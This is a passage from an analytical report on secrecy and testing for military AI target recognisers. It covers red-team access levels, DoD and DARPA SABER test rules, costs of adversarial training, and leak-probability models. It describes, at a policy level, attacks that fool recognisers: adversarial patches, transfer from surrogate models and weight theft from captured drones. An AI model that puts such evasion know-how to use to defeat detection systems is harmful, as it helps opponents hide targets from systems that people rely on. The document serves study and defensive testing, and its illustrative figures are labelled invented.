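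This is a strong argument against publishing an unpatched flaw in a fielded recogniser, but it doesn't justify hiding the flaw from the crews who use the weapon. A crew that knows a certain pattern fools its drones can check suspicious vehicles by eye long before a new model is ready, though each person told could leak the information.

### Secret designs that do not rely on secrecy

The NSA keeps some ciphers classified but designs them to stay secure if they are exposed. It reserves one classified group, called Suite A, for especially sensitive communications. It has also allowed AES, a public cipher, to protect top-secret information since 2003, so it evidently does not think a cipher must be secret to be strong.

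Skipjack provides a rare check on this practice. In 1993 the government let five outside cryptographers study the classified design. They concluded that its strength did not depend on secrecy, and that the government needed secrecy for other reasons, such as to stop people from building compatible devices without the built-in access for police. After NSA published Skipjack in 1998, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, but not on the full cipher. The safety margin was thin, but the panel's conclusion held. TEA1 was also secret, but it turned out to be much weaker once someone read the design.

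A customer could not have told these two ciphers apart, because both had an advertised 80-bit key and a government's assurance. An army that classifies a recogniser therefore needs reviewers who can see the design and have no stake in the programme. Those reviewers also have to be told to examine the whole system. The 1993 panel's published verdict concerned the cipher, but Blaze found his flaw in the system around it. For a drone, the surrounding system includes the sensors, the score at which it attacks, the way it receives new models and any person who confirms the target.

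The reviewers could start by assuming that the enemy has the weights, and ask the designers to show that the rest of the system would limit the damage. If it would not, the army is relying on secrecy, so it should estimate how long the secret will last and plan to withdraw or replace the model by then.

Independent reviewers also need a way to make the owner act. Kim Zetter, who interviewed Murgatroyd for Zero Day, suggested that outside experts could study secret ciphers, give the owner time to fix problems and then publish their findings without the design. Murgatroyd had no objection as long as the experts kept the ciphers secret. An army could adapt the idea by sending classified findings to an auditor or a legislative committee with a deadline for a response. This might have helped the programme that had fixed one weakness in 20.

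Every reviewer could also leak the design, but if 500 people already have access to a model, adding 20 reviewers who are as trustworthy as the existing staff would raise the risk of an insider leak by only about 4%.

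## The attacker assumed in defence testing

A team that plays the enemy in a test must first decide what the enemy knows, unlike a reviewer, who can use the full design to look for any flaw. Armed forces usually want such a test to be threat-representative, meaning that the simulated enemy has the knowledge, tools and skill that intelligence analysts attribute to the real one. Analysts can assess an enemy's missiles or jammers from photographs, intercepted signals and captured examples. They have more difficulty estimating what an enemy knows about a recogniser's weights, because that depends on thefts and captures that the owner may not have noticed.

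### From threat assessment to red team

A large US weapons programme arrives at its simulated enemy in roughly five steps.

| Step | What it settles | Where attacker knowledge comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | The enemy's weapons, tactics and skills | Only if somebody asks what the enemy knows about this system |
| Risk assessment | Which attacks could stop the mission | As a judgement about which attacks are feasible |
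| Test plan | Which attacks to try, and with what resources | Only if the planners write it down |
| Red team's briefing | What the team receives before and during the test | Directly, because the team knows what it receives |
| Approval of the team | Whether the team is skilled enough to imitate the enemy | Hardly at all |

Intelligence analysts write the threat assessment, which for major programmes is called a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), a manual on whether weapons survive attack, requires testers to use "the latest Intelligence Community knowledge" and threats representative of real operations. A working group then does the risk assessment that guides the test plan, and repeats it as each major decision approaches.

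A red team is a group authorised to imitate an enemy's attacks. Nextgov's *Pentagon's cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024) says the Pentagon's cyber red teams attack new equipment in tests, assess live networks, and play the enemy in exercises, if possible by replicating a specific attacker's methods. The National Security Agency certifies these teams, and a January 2024 Department of Defense instruction sets processes for checking their skills. The Pentagon's inspector general had found that each part of the department staffed, trained and equipped its teams in its own way.

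Certification shows that a team can imitate a capable enemy, but not that the team started with the information a real enemy would have. Two equally skilled teams could test the same recogniser, one with its weights and the other with a photograph of the drone. Both could call their test threat-representative, but their results might be very different.

Cyber testers partly avoid this problem by running two tests. In the cooperative test, they work with the programme's staff to find as many weaknesses as they can. In the adversarial test, they act like the enemy. A 2014 memo from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, describes the adversarial test as a check on whether a unit can do its job while withstanding "validated and representative cyber threat activity". Testers can therefore assume far more knowledge in the first test than in the second without implying that any real enemy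 has it.

Bastian (2025), an Army officer who manages research at DARPA, said in the presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that, as of March 2025, AI had no equivalent of certified cyber red teams, and no organisation in the US Department of Defense had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams. A certified cyber team might break into a drone's computer without knowing how to compute a pattern that fools its camera. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for adding AI specialists to existing cyber red teams, partly because ordinary software flaws tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a wrong setting, whereas a model's failures can come from what it has learned.

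### What the manuals require

The Pentagon's manuals set requirements for testers, and its guidebooks explain how to meet them, according to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The main manual for AI, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), took effect in December 2024. It focuses on supervised learning, the type of training behind most target recognisers, and excludes generative AI.

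The manual requires survivability tests to "include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Evasion covers adversarial patches, and interrogation means querying a system for information. The glossary defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data "using AI techniques", which sounds more like ordinary data analysis than stealing a model. A programme could follow that definition without testing whether an enemy can copy its recogniser.

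The manual also tells test organisations to help write contracts that give them the developer's training data, architecture and "trained parameters" (the weights). The stated purpose is to check the developer's performance results. Testers with this access could also run a white-box attack, but the manual's procedures do not require one or specify how much the simulated enemy knows. A programme can therefore comply whether it uses the weights to test evasion or only tries to fool the model with paint.

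A separate guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), supports testing while developers are still building a system. A model's dependence on secrecy is cheapest to fix if they discover it at this stage, because the designers can still choose a different computer or add a sensor.

DOT&E wrote the AI manual, and the programmes it oversees need its approval to depart from the manual's requirements. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous number, and to give up its contractors. The requirements did not change, but the office had fewer people to question programmes that assumed an attacker would know little about their systems.

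In February 2026 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, issued another manual, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation*, which covers every system from early prototypes to equipment already in service. Testers must be independent of the developers and use tactics informed by "available current threat intelligence". A programme can satisfy that wording even if it has no intelligence about what an enemy has stolen. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, notes that the rules pay more attention to supply chains and will require more qualified staff and money.

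If a cyber team in one of these tests manages to copy the weights from a contractor's network, the AI testers no longer have to guess whether a white-box attack is realistic. But someone has to tell them the result, and different teams may run the cyber and AI tests years apart.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. British programmes also have to support claims of safety with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Any argument that a recogniser will keep working under attack relies on an assumption about what the attacker knows. If the programme states that assumption in the safety case, a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind it.

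### The National Academies' 2023 study

American defence researchers had noticed the problem before these manuals appeared. In *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020) described the plans of a working group from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. They thought attacks that transfer between models were especially important for government because outsiders may not have its models, and they judged that nobody had sufficiently studied how to evaluate a model's security.

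Three years later, a committee advising the Air Force agreed with the practitioners. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, a chapter of the committee's 2023 National Academies study, found that existing research considered attacks that need "unimpeded access to an underlying AI model". The committee thought such attacks were unlikely to be practical against fielded Air Force systems with their usual protections. It expected enemies to reach the AI mainly through ordinary cyber weaknesses.

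Later in the same chapter, the committee qualified this finding. It acknowledged that attacks designed on more accessible models may transfer to less accessible ones, and warned that exposed training and test data could help an enemy find ways to make the system fail. The finding is therefore a reasonable estimate of how rarely an enemy will have direct access to the model, but a poor reason to leave attacks that researchers first developed with such access out of testing.

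The committee recommended research on two scenarios. In one, the enemy fails to breach the Air Force's cyber security but uses camouflage, concealment and denial. In the other, it tries to break in and then uses various attacks on the AI. A captured drone fits neither scenario neatly, because the enemy gets the model without breaking into any network. The omission matters more for a cheap drone that its owner expects to lose than for an aircraft that normally returns to base.

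The study also called the benchmark datasets commonly used in academic attack research inadequate for simulating attacks in operations. It noted that defences built against known attacks do not work against new ones. A threat-representative test that includes only attacks already seen in the field would not show whether a defence works against new ones.

### DARPA's SABER programme

In March 2025, DARPA announced a programme to test attacks on military AI outside the laboratory. In most earlier demonstrations, researchers had complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The programme's web page, *SABER*, concludes that the security risks of battlefield AI in operations "remain largely unknown".

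SABER aims to build an exemplary AI red team that combines physical tricks, adversarial AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. It is due to last 24 months, with two nine-month exercises. In the first, the team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

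DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the exercises will try "white-box, gray-box, black-box, and hidden-box levels of access". The FAQ does not define hidden-box, but it uses the term in answer to a question about "no box", so it probably means an attacker who cannot submit inputs. DARPA plans to vary how much the red team learns about each system and measure the effect, which is the most useful part of the design for the dispute over attacker knowledge. The red team can learn from each assessment but will not have a running exchange with the system's operators, which is closer to battlefield feedback than unlimited queries would be.

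Bastian's presentation scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the θ values are weights that add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team. The slides list the drone's mission failure rate as the measure under attack, but R would then fall as the attack improved, so they presumably mean the success rate. The programme's formal target is a 20% rise in R by the third experiment of each exercise, with a goal of 40% by the fourth.

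Suppose the three terms have equal weight and the team begins with P = 0.6, T = 0.5 and C = 0.4, which makes R equal to 2. If the team reduces T to 0.25 and C to 0.22 but leaves P unchanged, R rises to 2.8. The team has then reached the 40% goal, although the vehicle is no slower than before. The change is still an improvement for an attacker, but P has to be reported separately to show how much damage an attack does.

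The same formula could distort a comparison between levels of access. A team that receives the weights from DARPA spends no time or money stealing them, so its attack may appear to require less of both than a real enemy's. The testers could correct for this by adding an estimate of the time and money the theft would take, or by comparing only P across the four levels.

SABER does not include work on defences, though the red team will share feedback with the systems' developers. Much of the evidence is also unavailable to the public, because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

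The software company Kitware announced in May 2026 that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks for SABER and take part in field tests (Kitware, 2026). The defence company BAE Systems is also working on SABER, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. If the 24 months began with Kitware's award, the first exercise would end around mid-2027 and the second in early 2028.

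### White-box and black-box tests in HEART

Testers who cannot wait for SABER can use HEART, a free software library that extends IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for military testing. HEART's *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks* treats a white-box attack as the defender's worst case, but says such an attack can still fail. In HEART, a black-box attacker can always observe the model's outputs, and testers measure the attack mainly by how many queries it needs.

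A tester can make the black-box test more realistic by limiting queries to the number an enemy could plausibly make. If that number is zero, this type of black-box attack can't work, because it depends on the model's answers. The tester then has to build a surrogate, as an enemy without feedback would, and measure how well attacks on it transfer to the real model. If a report mentions only "black-box testing", readers can't tell whether the attacker had 10,000 clear answers or none.

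### One recogniser tested at four levels

Suppose a surveillance drone's recogniser finds 95 of 100 undisguised trucks. The drone also sends its video to a ground station, where a filter looks for computed patterns and alerts an analyst if it detects any. A truck counts as found if either the recogniser or the analyst spots it. Red teams disguise trucks using four different levels of knowledge about the system, and the drone makes 100 passes for each level. All the results here are invented.

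| Level | What the red team receives | Trucks found | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information only | Brochures, news photographs and free software | 88 | Resistance to paint, netting and borrowed patterns |
| Surrogate with similar data | The same, plus images like those used in training | 70 | How well attacks transfer |
| Captured unit | A drone in the state an enemy would find it | 45 | How long the drone's protection lasts, and what a working copy is worth |
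| Full design plus defences | Weights, code, thresholds and the ground-station filter | 20 | What still works when nothing is secret |

The first result differs from the 95 trucks found without a disguise by only seven in 100, which could be due to chance. The other gaps are large enough to be informative. An enemy that obtained a drone could hide about 25 more trucks in every 100 than one with a good surrogate. An enemy that also obtained the design of the filter, which is not on the drone, could hide another 25. The army therefore has a strong reason to protect the ground station as well as the drone.

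Each result would mislead on its own. If the report gives only the 88, a commander may keep trusting the system after a drone has come down behind enemy lines. If it gives only the 20, the commander may reject a system that works well against the disguises now in use. If it gives only the 70, the commander will not know how a capture would affect the system.

The figure of 45 depends heavily on how long the red team had. If the team cannot read the encrypted drive in the two weeks it is given, it has to fall back on its surrogate, and the drone finds about 70 trucks again. The report should then claim only that the protection held for two weeks, not that the recogniser resists an enemy with a captured drone, because a state laboratory might read the drive in two months and then hide far more trucks.

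A team that has seen the weights cannot forget them, so one team should work from the least knowledge to the most, or a separate team should take each level. Some of the improvement between levels may then come from practice, if one team runs every test, or from differences in skill, if separate teams do. Giving separate teams the same time and budget reduces the effect of skill differences but doesn't remove it.

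### Outdated threat assessments and impossible tests

A threat-representative test becomes outdated when the enemy changes tactics after the threat assessment is written. *Are You REDy?* quotes an account of the 2025 missile war between Iran and Israel, in which Iran varied its launch sites, timing and patterns of attack until it found gaps in Israel's defences. Iran fired fewer missiles as the war went on, but a larger share of them got through. The war lasted 12 days, much less time than a programme usually takes to revise its threat assessment and test plan.

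An enemy's tools can also improve before analysts notice. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two OpenAI models beat the hardest simulated network built by Britain's AI Security Institute. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April 2026. Nobody was defending the harder network, so the result does not show that a model could steal weights from an alert contractor. But an assessment written that spring could easily have underestimated how many enemies would be able to attempt such a theft by December.

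The lack of public examples makes analysts more likely to underestimate the attacker. If they have never seen an enemy use a computed pattern, they may leave it out of the assessment, and the red team then has no reason to test one. The weakness goes undetected until an enemy exploits it.

The opposite danger is that a worst-case test rejects every recogniser and so does not help an army choose one. Programme officials may also dismiss the result as unrealistic, as some did with earlier cyber tests. They would be right if the red team could change image files in ways that no soldier could reproduce with paint.

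A test can assume that an attacker has full knowledge of a model but limited physical powers. RAND's researchers had the weights of their detectors and still could not hide a Jeep from them with printed patches. SABER judges attacks by whether a vehicle slows down or a drone fails its mission. A system can pass such a test if its other sensors or its operators make up for the model's mistakes. The objection that everything fails a white-box test is therefore much stronger for tests on image files than for tests in the field.

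Testing at several levels also makes an outdated threat assessment less harmful. In the invented example, an army that loses a drone can consult the captured-unit result the next day, without waiting for a new assessment or another test. This requires 400 passes instead of 100. Testers can reduce that number by trying most patterns on recorded images first and taking only the best ones outdoors, though they may then miss a crude disguise that works better in the field than in recorded images.

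## Choosing an assumption for a particular system

Tests at several levels of attacker knowledge show how much harm a leak would do. To choose a design, an army also has to estimate how likely a leak is, how soon the enemy could exploit it and what protection would cost. A simple model can combine these estimates. The probabilities in the examples below are assumptions, chosen to show how the choice of design depends on them.

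### How quickly the risk builds up

Suppose the enemy has a probability p of getting a readable copy of a model each time the army fires a munition, or in each year that a site operates. If these chances are independent, the enemy fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that it has succeeded at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For example, an army might fire a munition 200 times a month. If 5% of rounds fail to explode, the enemy recovers half of those, and it can read the model in a fifth of the rounds it recovers, the probability p that a single shot gives the enemy the model is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5%. The probability that the enemy has the model is then 63% after one month and 95% after three.

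If a recogniser runs only at a guarded site and a spy or intruder has a 2% chance of copying it each year, the probability that the enemy has it after ten years is 18%.

| System | Assumed p | Period | Chance the enemy has the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition | 0.5% per shot | 1 month | 63% |
| Munition | 0.5% per shot | 3 months | 95% |
| Munition, encrypted | 0.05% per shot | 1 month | 10% |
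| Munition, encrypted | 0.05% per shot | 1 year | 70% |
| Guarded site | 0.5% per year | 10 years | 5% |
| Guarded site | 2% per year | 10 years | 18% |
| Guarded site | 10% per year | 10 years | 65% |

With encryption, the enemy can read the munition's model in one recovered round in 50 instead of one in five. This delays the leak by months, but a leak is still likely within a year. The guarded site is safe for a decade only if its annual risk really is low.

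Wrecks are not fully independent, because an enemy who learns to read one encrypted drive can probably read the others. Suppose there is an even chance that the enemy can break the protection, and that p is 1% if it can and zero otherwise. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of a leak is now 43% after one month and never rises above 50%. The formula therefore overstates the risk of a first leak when the wrecks' chances of leaking share a cause. However, an enemy who has broken the protection will get about two readable models a month, including each new version.

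### From a leak to a working attack

The enemy needs time to turn a leaked model into a disguise, and the army may replace the model first. Let R be the number of months between replacements, L the months the enemy needs to get from a leak to a working disguise, and λ the average number of leaks per month. If R is longer than L, the enemy can use the disguise for an average share of the model's service life equal to

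F = [(R − L) − (1 − e^(−λ(R − L))) / λ] / R

A leak helps the enemy only if it happens in the first R − L months. The second term subtracts the average part of that period that passes before the first leak. The table assumes that L is five months, the midpoint of a Ukrainian laboratory's estimate for countermeasures to Russian drones.

| System | Leaks per month | Replaced every | Share of service life under informed attack |
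|---|---|---|---|
| Munition | 1 | 12 months | 50% |
| Munition | 1 | 6 months | 6% |
| Munition, encrypted | 0.1 | 12 months | 16% |
| Missile fired 5 times a month | 0.025 | 5 years | 42% |
| Guarded site, 2% per year | 0.0017 | 10 years | 9% |
| Guarded site, 2% per year | 0.0017 | 12 months | 0.3% |

The missile's model leaks 40 times less often than the munition's, but the enemy can exploit it for almost as large a share of its life because the army takes five years to replace it. A rarely fired weapon is therefore not necessarily safer. All these shares are underestimates if patterns designed on the old model also fool its replacement.

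### What robust training costs and achieves

The main way to make a model resist an informed attacker is to train it on images altered to fool it (adversarial training), but this usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 image classifiers trained this way with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the adversarially trained models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture. The most robust one correctly classified 78.8% of unaltered images and 62.1% of attacked ones. On sets of smaller photographs, the average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points. The newest of these classifiers dates from 2024, so later ones may do better.

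A detector's task is harder because it must find objects as well as name them. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, trained detectors on images with faint changes to every pixel. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, added strong patches to such images to prepare a detector for printed patches and patterned clothing. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) covers software that locates a camera by matching its view to stored pictures, a method some drones use to navigate. The table gives each study's own accuracy score out of 100.

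| Task and attack | Score on ordinary images | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Find 80 kinds of object, faint changes | 62.2 → 49.3 | 0.1 → 25.5 |
| Find people, patch | 96.2 → 95.4 | 37.3 → 77.6 |
| Find people, patterned clothing | 86.4 → 92.5 | 0.2 → 60.2 |
| Recognise places, SuperVLAD model | 4.6 points lower | 0 → 47.3 |
| Recognise places, BoQ model | 4.7 points lower | 0 → 55.3 |

The number of points lost depends heavily on the test. Li, Chen and Hu's detector lost 13 points on 80 kinds of object, but the same method lost only 0.3 points when Li, Zhu and colleagues tested it on pictures of people, which an ordinary detector already finds easily. Telling similar vehicles apart is closer to the 80-object test. Small objects are a particular weakness. By a stricter measure, the score of Li, Chen and Hu's detector on small objects fell from 24.3 to 15.0 in ordinary images, and was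 only 5.6 under attack. This matters most for surveillance, because a vehicle seen from high altitude covers few pixels.

The training method also matters. On the two place-recognition models, plain adversarial training provided no robustness when the loss in clean accuracy was 5 points or less. It eventually provided slightly more robustness than the new method, but lost roughly three times as much clean accuracy.

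Robust training can help even if the enemy never obtains the weights. Li, Zhu and colleagues designed two kinds of patch using an ordinary detector, then tested them on that detector and a robust one. The ordinary detector scored 31.7 and 54.4, and the robust one scored 90.9 and 86.3. An enemy who designs patterns on a public model would probably do badly against a robust model derived from it.

Estimates of how much computation adversarial training takes vary widely. Raff and colleagues put it at 100 to more than 1,000 times as much as ordinary training. Li, Chen and Hu used a shortcut in which each calculation updates both the attack and the weights. It took about as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting detectors were about as robust as those trained with the full method, which took 20 times as long. PBCAT took 44 hours on eight Nvidia 3090 graphics cards.

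Both detector studies started from a network that other researchers had already made robust on ImageNet. No such network existed for the YOLO family when PBCAT appeared, so an army that uses YOLO may have to train one first. More computing power is not a complete solution either. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that, with the methods of the time, matching human performance on small photographs altered to fool the network would take 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips.

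A robust model may also resist only the attacks its developers expected. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a specific type and strength of attack, and that detector defences with mathematical guarantees are still at an early stage. *AdROD* (2026) found that a detector trained against one kind of patch and object did noticeably worse against others. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, adversarial training only cut an attack's success rate against a colour-and-infrared detector from 78% to 52%.

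Adversarial training can lose all its benefit on unfamiliar data. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested eleven versions of it on software that detects doctored faces. Six of the versions used a single type of attack. Attacks designed on a different architecture worked 69% of the time against detectors without adversarial training, and 14% to 44% of the time against detectors trained with those six versions. On a second collection of faces, which the detectors had not trained on, the rates were 56% without the training and 49% to 66% with it. An army that moves a robust recogniser to a new theatre should therefore test its resistance to attack again.

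### When robustness is worth its price

An army pays for lost clean accuracy on every undisguised target and gains only on disguised ones. Let z be the loss in points on undisguised targets, g_u the gain against disguises by an uninformed enemy, and g_i the gain against disguises by an informed one. If all misses are equally costly, the robust model is better when the share of targets that carry a computed pattern exceeds

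z / [z + (1 − F)·g_u + F·g_i]

This example assumes a loss of 6 points, a gain of 5 against an uninformed enemy and a gain of 20 against an informed one. With yearly replacement, the robust model is better for the munition (F = 50%) if more than 32% of targets carry a pattern, and for the guarded site if more than 54% do. If developers can reduce the loss to 1 point, these thresholds fall to 7% and 17%. In this example, the size of the loss therefore affects the decision more than the chance of a leak does.

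The threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of miss is. If missing a disguised target is three times as harmful as missing an ordinary one, the munition's threshold falls from 32% to 14%, with the loss still at 6 points.

Public evidence suggests that few vehicles carry computed patterns today, so an army could train a robust model now, keep it in reserve and field it when patterns become common. The army would have to watch for these patterns, and it would be unprepared if the enemy held one back for a single attack.

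### Five types of system

| System | Secrets likely to last | Assumption for design | Assumption for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expendable drone | Keys loaded at launch, models not yet in service | The enemy has the current model within weeks | Full knowledge, before each release |
| Costly missile | Weights, until the first long campaign | The enemy gets the model during its service life | A captured missile, then full knowledge |
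| Surveillance aircraft | Weights, if the model stays on the ground | The enemy has a good surrogate and knows the usual routes | A surrogate, then full knowledge, at realistic distances |
| Guarded analysis centre | Weights and test reports, perhaps for years | The enemy has a good surrogate, and a leak is possible | Every level, by cleared testers |
| Public camera | Local settings, such as the alert threshold | The enemy owns the same product | Full knowledge |

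**Expendable drones.** Investigators have already read files from a recovered Russian drone, so the 0.5% in the first example is plausible, though nobody has published a real rate. Developers should put most of their effort into replacing the model often, and check that patterns designed on the old model fail against each new one. Keys loaded at launch can delay a leak, but a missing key could ground a drone.

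The budget for an expensive missile leaves more room for a second type of sensor and tamper-resistant hardware. Its main weakness is that it is slow to replace, so the designers should make its model easy to update while the missile is in storage. An army that has fired only a few of these missiles can reasonably expect the weights to still be secret, but it should not expect them to stay secret through a long war.

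Most printed patterns already fail against surveillance aircraft because of distance. Zhang and colleagues argue that the huge patterns needed at high altitude suit only targets that seldom move. They also recommend running each image through the recogniser at several sizes, since a pattern that works at one size is unlikely to work at all of them. This takes more computing but doesn't reduce secrecy, so it is probably a better first step than robust training, which does poorly on small objects. If developers train for robustness, they should check for false alarms as well as missed vehicles. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of aerial car detection, reports average precision alongside the detector's confidence for this reason.

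A guarded analysis centre can replace a model in one building, and it has the power and space to run several networks on each image. It can therefore use defences that are too slow for a drone, and its analysts can check doubtful results. Secrecy also helps more here. Raff and colleagues cite work in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time in realistic settings, compared with 100% for fully informed attackers. That gap is much wider than the one RAND measured, so the centre should measure the gap for its own systems before relying on either figure.

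The exposure formula is of little use for a public camera on open sale, because an opponent can buy one. Hiding which product a city has installed protects some detectors better than others. In *AdvSerial*, patterns designed on the D-DETR detector hid people from YOLO detectors about 74% of the time, but patterns designed on YOLO detectors hid people from D-DETR only 16% to 62% of the time. Robust training is more attractive here than for most weapons, since the product may stay in use for years and the training reduces accuracy least on finding people. When Li, Zhu and colleagues ran their detector on four videos of people in real adversarial clothing, it found them in most frames.

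### Unknown probabilities, unnoticed leaks and shared models

Nobody can measure p for a real weapon with much confidence, but an army can ask how small p would have to be for secrecy to be safe to assume. To keep the chance of a leak below 10% over a year, the munition in the example would need a p of less than about 1 in 23,000 shots. To be 95% confident that p is that low, testers would have to fire about 68,000 rounds without producing a readable wreck. No programme will fire that many, so the designers should assume a leak.

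At the guarded site, a leak within ten years is more likely than not if the annual risk exceeds 6.7%. A clean record is weak evidence that the risk is lower. Even with an annual risk of 20%, a site would have an 11% chance of going ten years without a leak. Its owner might also miss a leak, as the US Navy did with John Walker.

An army that replaces a model only after it notices a leak may therefore act far too late. Replacing the model on a fixed schedule does not require noticing a leak, and in the table above it reduces the guarded site's share of time under informed attack from 9% to 0.3%. Where possible, different staff and computers should handle each new model, or the same spy may copy it too. The time needed for testing limits how often the army can replace the model.

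One leak can also affect every weapon with the same model on the same day, a danger the averages don't show. If a guarded centre uses the munition's model, the centre's risk rises from 2% a year to at least 63% in the first month, however good its guards are. An army should therefore avoid using the same model in a well-protected system and an expendable one.

An army can also divide its fleet among several models. Suppose the 200 munitions fired each month carry 20 different models in equal numbers. The enemy would have, on average, one of the 20 models after a month and nine after a year. A truck with a pattern that hides it from one model might still be visible to the others. Each model needs its own training and tests, and the benefit shrinks if the models are alike. Li, Chen and Hu found that attacks transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone, the part of the network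 that extracts features from the image. An army that divides its fleet should therefore vary the backbone, not just retrain the same one.
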